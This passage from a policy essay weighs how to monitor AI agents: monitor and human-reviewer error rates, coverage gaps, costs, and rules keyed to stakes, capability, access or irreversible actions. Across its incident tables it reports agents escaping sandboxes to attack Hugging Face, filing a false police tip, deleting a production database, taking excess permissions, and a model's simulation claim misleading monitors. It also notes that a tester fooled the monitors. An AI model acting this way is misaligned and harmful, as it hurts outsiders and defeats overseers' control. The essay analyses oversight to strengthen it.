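The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it lets through about one in nine of the real oversteps the filter caught. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the whole system could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

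Greater depth did not always improve the results. The monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. When Anthropic added those, the monitor did worse on the oversteps. The company thinks a shorter record is easier to read and makes the agent's account less likely to influence the decision.

### The cost of false alarms

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says the monitor uses "a small number of extra tokens" per action. In August 2026 the company stopped charging subscribers for the monitor. This suggests the cost is low, although a company might also absorb a larger cost to encourage use of a feature.

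When a monitor sends its alerts to people, reviewing false alarms can cost more than running the monitor. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of a million runs, people have to review 1,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each, that takes about 167 hours, or roughly a month of one person's work.

Most of those hours go to harmless runs. If ten of the million runs are bad and the monitor flags eight of them, reviewers get 1,008 alerts, of which less than 1% are real. At $10 per review, finding each real case costs about $1,260. That would be too much to spend on catching a misplaced meeting, but well worth it for a leak that could cost millions.

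The chance of an error grows with the number of actions a monitor checks. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions and an agent takes 200 actions that need checking, the run has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming errors are independent. Actual rates can be lower. At Gusto, a payroll software company, the monitor blocked something in about 10% of sessions, and that figure includes actions it was right to block.

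Anthropic handles most of these decisions without human reviewers. When the monitor blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue, and the system returns to manual approval only after repeated blocks. A false alarm then requires one retry instead of ten minutes of a reviewer's time. The same approach would be riskier in a hospital, where wrongly blocking an action could delay treatment.

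Cheap monitoring can also cover jobs that nobody would choose for close review. An Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude picked a role with full administrative control of the account. The monitor detected the mismatch. A company that monitored only its high-stakes tasks would probably have left this one out.

### How well people review

Anthropic also tested how well human reviewers, whom the monitor replaces, catch dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in which they approved or refused an agent's commands one at a time. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The monitor blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

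The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Using both the testers and the monitor would have added little over the monitor alone, because the testers caught just six commands that the monitor let through.

Anthropic sells the monitor that did better. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than most programmers do, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more attentive. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. This evidence is weaker because people who choose manual approval may do different work.

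People review some things more carefully than this. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run single commands, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. They may reject many plans over taste rather than safety, but they evidently read them. An engineer who gets one well-chosen question a day could do far better than the testers did.

A careful reviewer still needs to know what to read. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its answer was close enough to the correct one to pass the laboratory's check. When the researchers reviewed how the agent had reached its answer, they found that it had used a single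 fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to be close to the average.

Checking the final answer is quick but would have missed this fault, while reading every step can take far longer than ten minutes. Passi and Singh cite an experiment in which five cooperating agents answered a geography question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that would take about half an hour to read. At that pace, reviewing 1,000 alerts would take 500 hours. Passi and Singh therefore want developers to show reviewers the few details that reveal a failure in time to act, instead of a complete log. Their fieldwork explains how reviews fail, but it can't be used to estimate the failure rate.

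Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) worry in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewing agents gradually makes people worse at it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare failure that needs a person. Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea to agents by reviewing earlier research, without running a new experiment.

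The evidence for short-term fatigue is fairly direct, because Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session. The evidence that people who oversee agents lose skill over the long term is weaker. Some of it is programmers' own accounts, and some concerns other activities, such as essay writing, where a study found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as they happen. This is a good reason to expect a heavier burden, but it does not show how fast skills decline.

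If reviewers tire, sending them more alerts can reduce the number of real problems they catch. An organisation should therefore set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. If alerts exceed that load, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause less important ones or add reviewers. The paper also recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and reserving human review for actions that are, for example, irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact.

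Anthropic had to do something similar in spring 2026. It uses automated checks to find faulty training environments (the practice tasks its models learn on), and staff must judge each one flagged. Anthropic was producing new environments faster than its systems could vet them, and some reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms. In April it froze changes to these environments for about a month while it rebuilt the process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use during the freeze.

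*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting known errors among the items that people review, as do Mitchell and colleagues. This measures r for people the same way Apollo Research measures it for monitors. A reviewer who starts missing planted errors may need a break or a different task. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are also workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance.

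### Coverage inside AI companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) examined whether AI models at four companies could start "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's permission to pursue their own goals. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode about the findings, explains that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones. But the models were still too bad at key parts of the process to do meaningful damage.

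METR's David Rein spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring of agents. He found broad permissions and cloud computing jobs that no monitor covered. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), he could disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. However, nobody was monitoring his notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that monitors that also covered these would have caught him almost immediately, so current models would find it very hard to do what he did. This reassuring conclusion depends on monitoring a model's reasoning as well as its actions. METR planned a second round of tests within months, and models have improved considerably since the first.

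A company can also leave a gap in monitoring when it isn't trying to save money. The eleven-month failure of Anthropic's chemical and biological filters affected the platforms where outside workers talk with its models and rate them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the usual records didn't show what the filters would have caught.

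An overall coverage figure could hide such a gap. If Anthropic's models had handled 50 billion exchanges in those eleven months, the filters could have covered 99.7% of them and still missed every exchange on these platforms. GovAI therefore asks companies to report coverage separately for each type of deployment, along with the delay between an attack and its detection.

GovAI also found that outsiders cannot judge how well Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that publish such information, review their agents' work after the fact. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but not how many of those flags pass later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees flag independently, but this shows little about the monitor if employees notice only obvious cases.

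Apollo Research's monika_j and Hobbhahn propose testing coverage inside a company. An independent evaluator could do this by comparing a list of every computing job that uses a model with a list of every job that a monitor read. Any job only on the first list is a gap. This takes much less work than reading transcripts, and it could have found the cloud jobs that Rein identified. But it depends on a complete list of jobs that use a model, which the company may not have.

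### Splitting the money between monitors and people

In the earlier example of a calendar agent with broad access, suppose the company has $30,000 a year to monitor a million runs, one of which will leak customer records. A monitor costs 1 cent per run, a human review costs $10, and a person who reviews the leaking run has an 80% chance of recognising the leak.

The company could spend all its money on random reviews, or it could have a monitor read every run and send 1,000 alerts to people. If the monitor flags the leak 60% of the time, the chance of catching it is 60% × 80%, or 48%.

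A third plan adds a second monitor, which costs 10 cents per flagged run. The company can then make the first monitor more sensitive, so it flags 10,000 runs and catches the leak 80% of the time. If the second monitor performs like the one in Claude Code, it removes about 95% of the false alarms and misses one real case in nine, leaving about 500 alerts for people to review.

| Plan | Cost | Chance of catching the leak |
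|---|---|---|
| People review 3,000 random runs | $30,000 | 0.24% |
| One monitor, and people review 1,000 alerts | $20,000 | 48% |
| Two monitors, and people review 500 alerts | $16,000 | 57% |

The third plan is the cheapest and most effective, but its effectiveness depends heavily on the reviewers. If they did as badly as Anthropic's testers, its chance of catching the leak would fall from 57% to about 10%. The company could avoid this dependence by letting the monitors block suspicious actions immediately and having people review them afterwards. The chance of stopping the leak would then be about 71%. The monitors would also wrongly block about 500 actions a year, which is a small inconvenience when the agent's job is moving meetings.

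The bank with the loan model should divide its money differently from the software company, which needs a monitor on every run, because the bank's errors are frequent and each costs much less. If the model scores 10,000 applications with a 1% error rate and each error costs $1,000, a $10 review of a random application saves only $8 on average, assuming that reviewers recognise 80% of errors and can correct them in time. If a simple automated check can pick out 500 applications that contain half of the 100 errors, reviewing those costs $5,000 and saves about $40,000. The bank therefore needs reviewers who understand lending and have time to correct individual scores.

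## What the cases show about each rule, and rules that combine them

The organisations behind the main incidents of 2026 had different reasons for how closely they monitored their agents, and they chose different remedies.

| Case | What set the level of monitoring | What the monitoring missed | What the remedy scales with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hacking tests | The setting: most internal coding work had reasoning monitors, but these tests did not | Message boards and the attack on Hugging Face | Capability and setting |
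| Anthropic's tests on a partner's systems | The setting, and trust that the tests were offline | Four cases of unauthorised access to real systems | The setting: cybersecurity tests first, then most internal use |
| AISI's test with internet access | A judgement about earlier, weaker models | 19 actions against outsiders over three days | Access: staff must justify it each time |
| Haiku's web tasks | The instructions, which listed banned actions | A false police tip, for 72 days | Access: no live internet in internal evaluations |
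| PocketOS's coding agent | Apparently the belief that the job could affect only a test environment | The use of a token that could delete live data | The action: a delay before deletion |

Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, made the change in the last row. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway applied its existing 48-hour delay on deletions more broadly.

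These organisations relied mostly on assumptions about the setting, and none appears to have followed a pure stakes rule or a pure capability rule. OpenAI and PocketOS underestimated what their agents could reach, as did Anthropic in the tests on its partner's systems. AISI knew its agents could use the open internet, and Anthropic knew Haiku could, but neither foresaw what the agents would do there. PocketOS could have noticed the danger with a better inventory of access, but AISI would have learned nothing new from one.

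The cases also differ in how long the problem took to discover. PocketOS learned of the deletion almost immediately because its business stopped working. AISI took three days and OpenAI eight, counting from the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic took 72 days to find the police tip and about seven months to find its oldest cybersecurity incident. The longest delays came when the agents had affected only outsiders. A company usually notices its own losses without special monitoring, but it may learn of harm to outsiders only by looking for it, and it has less to gain from paying for the search. This is a reason for the law to require some monitoring.

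The remedies are weak evidence about which rule is best, because each organisation was responding to the failure it had just had.

### The argument for stakes

Several writers want rules to follow the use of AI and not the model. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quotes, argued that governments should regulate high-risk applications, such as those in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, instead of the development of models. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, make a similar case against laws that use training computation as a proxy for risk. The argument for a stakes rule has three premises:

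1. AI does harm through its uses.
2. People can classify those uses in advance.
3. The burden of oversight should fall where harm is likely.

If all three are true, oversight should scale with the stakes of the use.

Frazier and Reddie compare a large Ford pickup with a small Fiat to support the claim that harm comes from how a technology is used. The Ford is more powerful, but an experienced driver taking it down a city street at 10 miles an hour is less dangerous than an inexperienced teenager driving the Fiat at 90. Drivers of both cars must obey the same speed limits.

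An agent, however, can act outside its assigned task, whereas a car goes where its driver steers it. PocketOS used its agent for work in staging, and the agent deleted the production database. A defender of the stakes rule could reply that the "use" covered everything the agent could reach, including the stray token. Frazier and Reddie might accept this, since they count the circumstances of deployment as part of the context. But then a company can't classify the use from a description of the job alone. It also has to find out what the agent can access.

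Their main proposal doesn't require this. They would have an industry body or a government agency rate each model by how well its training data suit the intended use. For example, a model trained mostly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals may do badly with records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. Such ratings could reduce task errors but would do little about out-of-task actions, because a model with ideal training data can still use a password that nobody gave it.

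Classifying uses in advance works well for the bank's loan model, which has one output and few possible purposes, but it is harder for agents. Haiku's job, for example, was to invent tasks on random web pages, so nobody could have listed its uses. *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026) points out that nobody can foresee every task, tool and context that a general system will meet, since some of the tools do not exist yet when a regulator certifies the system. Stoica makes this objection to capability tests, but he also criticises the EU for relying on an intended purpose that the developer defines before release.

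Frazier and Reddie suggest that a model's rating could expire, sooner in some contexts than in others. This would help if a company's use of a model changed over months, but it would not have helped PocketOS, because its classification of the job as routine was correct until seconds before the deletion.

The premise about burdens is the most persuasive of the three. Howard warns that if creators of general-purpose tools are liable for how others use them, only big companies with well-funded legal teams will be able to create such tools. But a supporter of a capability rule can also agree that burdens should fall where harm is likely. The two sides disagree about where harm is likely, and an agent with a minor task and broad access can be more likely to cause harm than a weak model with an important task.

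Rules on uses can also create more work than rules on models. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* gives the example of making models resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. A government can ask the few companies that build the models to do this once, or it can have many regulators ask everyone who uses them. Suppose the work costs $1 million at each of five developers, for a total of $5 million, or $5,000 at each of 20,000 deployers, for a total of $100 million. Regulating models saves this money only when developers can fix the problem. A developer cannot check which shared drives each customer has opened to an agent, so some duties have to fall on deployers.

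### The argument for capability

The case for a capability rule also has three premises:

1. A general-purpose agent can do harm beyond its task.
2. The description of the task therefore does not limit the harm.
3. Developers can measure capability.

The incidents support the first two premises for agents that can act on other systems. But the conclusion that oversight should scale with capability also needs the premise that harm rises mainly with capability. That premise is the weakest part of the argument, because the harm an agent can do also depends on its access.

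A capability rule would therefore give too little oversight to a weak model with broad access, such as Haiku, and too much to a strong model that can only return a number, such as a more powerful replacement for the bank's loan model.

A supporter of the capability rule can answer that we can never be certain what a strong model has access to. OpenAI thought its agents were offline, but they found a way onto the internet. This answer is convincing for a model that, like those agents, can run code and is connected to other services. It is much less convincing for a model whose only output is a score between 0 and 100, because it has no way to act on the software around it.

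Capability is also hard to measure. Laws measure training computation, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that developers and users can add capability after training by letting a model reason for longer, having it try a problem many times, or connecting it to tools and long-term memory. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that does much more work on each answer. The first model would be at the threshold in California's and New York's laws, and the second would be far below even the EU's lower threshold.

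Lawmakers must define which models a law covers. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a broad definition burdens relatively harmless models, while a narrow one lets risky models escape. New York's RAISE Act at first covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the output of larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 removed this provision, so a small model with much of a large model's ability can now fall outside the law.

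A capability rule can also exempt a model for reasons unrelated to capability. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the duty to report serious incidents helps regulators learn of dangers they would otherwise miss. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of that attack, because OpenAI had built it for internal research and did not intend to release it.

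Stoica objects to capability rules on principle. He argues that every person is capable of crime, yet societies punish harmful acts, assign liability and maintain institutions that watch for trouble rather than locking everyone up as a precaution. He would treat AI similarly, with continuous independent assessment of how systems behave after release.

The comparison is a stronger argument against banning capable models than against monitoring them, since monitoring restricts a model much less than prison restricts a person. It also leaves out two differences between people and models. Employees know that they could lose their jobs or go to prison, but it is unclear whether any such threat deters a model. And one employee's dishonesty does not make the others dishonest, whereas a company may run a million copies of a model with the same flaw. If the company starts monitoring only after the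 first harmful act, many copies may already have done the same thing.

Some writers would avoid choosing between regulating models and regulating uses. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, wants policy to focus on the companies that build AI and on who controls data, computing power and models, instead of on AI's outputs. The Carnegie Endowment would apply rules for frontier AI to large developers, alongside other forms of regulation. A rule based on the developer could cover all of OpenAI's tests without anyone deciding whether a particular test was risky or a particular model was above a threshold, but it would not cover PocketOS, a small company that used another company's model.

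### A monitor on every capable agent, with people added by stakes

One way to combine the rules is to run an automated monitor on every agent above some level of capability and have people also review agents with high-stakes tasks. The monitor mainly checks for out-of-task actions, which can occur in any job, while the reviewers mainly check for task errors, which matter most in jobs such as lending. Together they cover both terms of the expected-harm model.

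OpenAI estimates that a monitor on the ExploitGym test would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But someone could have classified the test as low-stakes, and if people responded only to alerts from high-stakes work, nobody would then have acted on this one. An organisation needs someone to answer serious alerts from every agent. It can then use stakes to decide which agents also get routine human review.

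The rule would also have put a monitor on AISI's test and on Anthropic's tests at its partner. A monitor might still have missed what happened, because Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation later misled Anthropic's offline monitors. PocketOS's agent used a strong model, so it would also have had a monitor if the rule applied to deployers as well as developers. That monitor would have had to block the command, because an alert would have come too late.

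The main gap is Haiku, which gets no monitor if "capable" means at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, as in OpenAI's rule. An organisation could close the gap by lowering the bar to any model that can use tools, but access to tools would then decide which agents get a monitor, and capability would hardly matter.

Reviewers may also be least reliable where this rule relies on them most, because they can lose skill and come to trust a system that is usually right. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies with error rates of around 55% in situations where pilots had the information to catch the system's mistake. Adding reviewers to high-stakes tasks would therefore improve safety less than one would expect from their number. The article recommends that rules require evidence that reviewers can override the system in practice.

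### Tiers set by access and autonomy

Another combined rule bases oversight on what the agent can access and how much it does without a person, regardless of the model's general ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, provides a scale for how much an agent does without a person. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Autonomy is therefore a design choice, so a very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

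| Level | User's role | How a calendar agent might work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | It suggests a new time when the user asks, and the user moves the meeting |
| 2 | Collaborator | It and the user divide the work, and the user can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | It plans and makes the changes, and asks the user about preferences |
| 4 | Approver | It works alone, but asks when it is stuck or about to do something consequential |
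| 5 | Observer | It works entirely alone, and the user can only read the log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from an agent's capacity to act, which depends on its tools. An agent that can only use a calculator might run all day unsupervised and still be unable to do much harm. A monitoring rule therefore needs measures of both autonomy and capacity to act.

For example, a company could define three levels of access: the data for the agent's own job, other people's files, and administrator rights or the open internet. Agents limited to the data for their own job would need only logs. Agents that work at autonomy level 4 or 5 and can open other people's files would need a monitor that alerts staff. Those with administrator rights or access to the open internet would need a monitor that can block actions. The calendar agent would need a monitor if it used a manager's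 login, but only logs if it had its own restricted account.

This rule does best in the two cases where the operator knew about the access. Haiku and the agents in AISI's test had access to the open internet and worked without a person approving their actions, so the rule would have put both in the top tier, regardless of Haiku's small size.

Setting tiers by access works worst when the operator is wrong about what the agent can access. OpenAI and Anthropic thought their tests were offline, and PocketOS thought its agent was confined to staging, so all three could have chosen a low tier. Anthropic later searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found several faulty sandbox settings that models had used, though no outside systems were compromised as a result. An organisation that sets tiers by access has to regularly test its sandboxes and look for stray credentials.

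Feng and colleagues propose certificates that could help keep such a classification up to date. An outside body would certify the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. If the developer added a tool that could change a database, it would have to renew the certificate. But PocketOS never knowingly added such a tool. Its agent found a token in a file, and a certificate would still have described an agent without that token.

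An agent's level of autonomy may also be hard to establish. Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", in which testers first let the agent work alone and then add help in stages until it succeeds often enough. The least help it needs determines its level. This doesn't measure whether the agent will break a rule when something blocks it, since an agent that gets past every obstacle by stealing passwords would also finish without help.

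Another weakness of Level 4 is that the user might approve everything without reading it. An agent also may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. A company that reduced monitoring because a person approves the important steps would need evidence that the person sometimes refuses.

### Review before irreversible actions

An organisation can review particular actions instead of classifying agents. An agent could read files and prepare drafts freely, but would need approval from a person or a separate monitor before it deleted data, made a payment, published something or sent information to a stranger. The same check would apply regardless of the model's capability or the task's stakes.

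The PocketOS case supports this rule most strongly because one command did almost all the damage. A check on deletions would have prevented that damage even if no one knew about the stray token. Railway's delay offers similar protection by making deletions reversible for 48 hours.

The rule would have worked for Haiku only if submitting a form counted as irreversible. The operator also has to enforce the check outside the model, because an agent responsible for stopping itself may continue. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a separate case where a Claude model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

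The attack on Hugging Face fits the rule less well because the agents built it up from many small steps. According to OpenAI, the first message on the agents' message board was a request for a missing file. A check on irreversible actions would not have applied to that request. It might have stopped the agents later, when they ran commands on Hugging Face's machines, but by then they had found and shared credentials.

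A broader check on actions could have worked earlier. OpenAI uses an automatic review system to control its models in production. After the incident, it ran this system on some of the agents' records and found that the system would have flagged many dangerous actions. The system can flag an action for being dangerous even if it can be undone.

An agent can also cause harm without taking any action that looks irreversible. For example, it might open a confidential file and use the contents in an ordinary reply to its user. The harm then comes from who sees the information.

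The rule can also produce too much work, because many ordinary actions are hard to undo. Suppose the calendar agent sends two messages in each of its million runs. If a person spent 30 seconds checking each one, the checks would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. If only one message in 1,000 had an attachment for somebody outside the company, checking just those would take about 17 hours. People would then miss any leak in the text of the other messages, but an automated monitor could check those.

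### The combined rules applied to the five cases

| Case | Monitor on capable agents, people added by stakes | Tiers by access and autonomy | Review before irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hacking tests | Probably an alert in time, if someone acts on it | Low tier if the company trusts its sandbox | Probably too late |
| Anthropic's tests on a partner's systems | Monitor required, but it may believe the agent's reasoning | Low tier if the company trusts that the test is offline | Could stop the malicious package, less likely to stop every break-in |
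| AISI's test | Monitor required | Top tier | Could stop the submission of malicious code |
| Haiku's web tasks | No monitor if the capability bar is high | Top tier | Works if submitting a form counts |
| PocketOS's coding agent | Works if the monitor can block | Low tier unless the company finds the token | Works |

In each of the five cases, at least one of the three combined rules would have placed a check on the agent that could plausibly have worked, but none of the rules is dependable in all five. The first depends on where the capability bar is set and how people respond to alerts, the second on accurate knowledge of what the agent can access, and the third on recognising the dangerous step.

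An organisation could use several of these checks together, and they would be most valuable if they failed for different reasons. A reasoning monitor and an action monitor that both accept an agent's claim to be in a simulation would miss the same attack. Railway's delay would still work because it does not depend on what the agent says.

The table was easier to fill in because the incidents had already happened. In hindsight, submitting a form should count as a sensitive action, but it is easy to leave out, as Anthropic's list of banned actions shows.

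### Objections to wide monitoring

All three combined rules involve monitoring many agents whose tasks look harmless. One objection is that this intrudes on users' privacy. An agent that handles someone's calendar, for example, may see medical appointments, job interviews and private messages. Ansari notes that monitoring each request to a model affects privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not, and that the law on such monitoring is much less developed than the technology.

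The objection is weak for the tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, because those agents were not working for members of the public. For office agents, a company can reduce the intrusion by running the monitor on its own systems and letting people see only the flagged runs. Some flagged runs would still contain private information, and the employer might use the records to judge its staff. A monitor that reads only the agent's actions would see less private information, but it would miss warning signs in the agent's reasoning. The company can avoid much of this trade-off by restricting the agent's access, since the monitor does not need to read private mail that the agent cannot open.

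Small deployers may also struggle with the cost. Stoica warns that continuous evaluation must not favour established companies over startups and open-source developers. He would scale obligations with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure, which would spare a small company whose agent has access to very little. A company like PocketOS might get no relief, because its agent could destroy data that many other businesses relied on.

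A vendor can make monitoring cheaper by building it into a product, as Anthropic has done with Claude Code, so that customers do not have to develop their own monitors. Legal risk may deter some companies more than cost does, because a monitor creates records that others could use against the company that runs it. Stoica therefore proposes safe harbours, or limits on liability, for companies that monitor in good faith, disclose incidents and fix problems quickly.

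False alarms cause a different problem, since a monitor that often interrupts harmless work will annoy people until they ignore it or switch it off. How readily a monitor should block depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose a wrongly blocked action costs C, and a harmful action that goes ahead costs H. If the monitor thinks an action has probability p of being harmful, blocking it is worthwhile when:

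p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + H)

For the calendar agent, a wrong block might cost $10 of a reviewer's time and a leak $5 million, so blocking is worthwhile if the chance of a leak is above about one in 500,000. In a hospital, wrongly delaying a treatment might cause $50,000 of harm on average and allowing a harmful one $500,000, so the monitor should block only if the chance of harm is above about 9%. High task stakes can therefore be a reason to block less readily and to have a qualified person available to decide quickly. No current monitor can reliably estimate a chance as small as one in 500,000, but the formula shows why one setting should not apply everywhere.

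The last objection concerns models that run on users' own machines, where developers cannot monitor them. A rule requiring a monitor on every agent would either miss these models or require surveillance of private computers. Ansari examined 20 ways to govern AI while people are using it and found that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. But these ratings come from major commercial providers and don't cover models on personal computers.

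A government could protect people's freedom to run local models and still require safeguards in the services those models act on. Railway's delay on covered deletions applies whether the command comes from a person, a commercial agent or a model on somebody's laptop. A police website can filter false tips without identifying who wrote them. Ansari finds that controls outside the model can keep working after retraining has removed the controls inside it.

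These safeguards protect only the services that adopt them, and they do not cover harm a model can do without contacting another service, such as damaging files on the same computer. They are also much weaker against people who intend harm. Ansari's ratings assume that whoever deploys the model cooperates, and none of the 20 methods was adequate against a highly capable state that did not cooperate.
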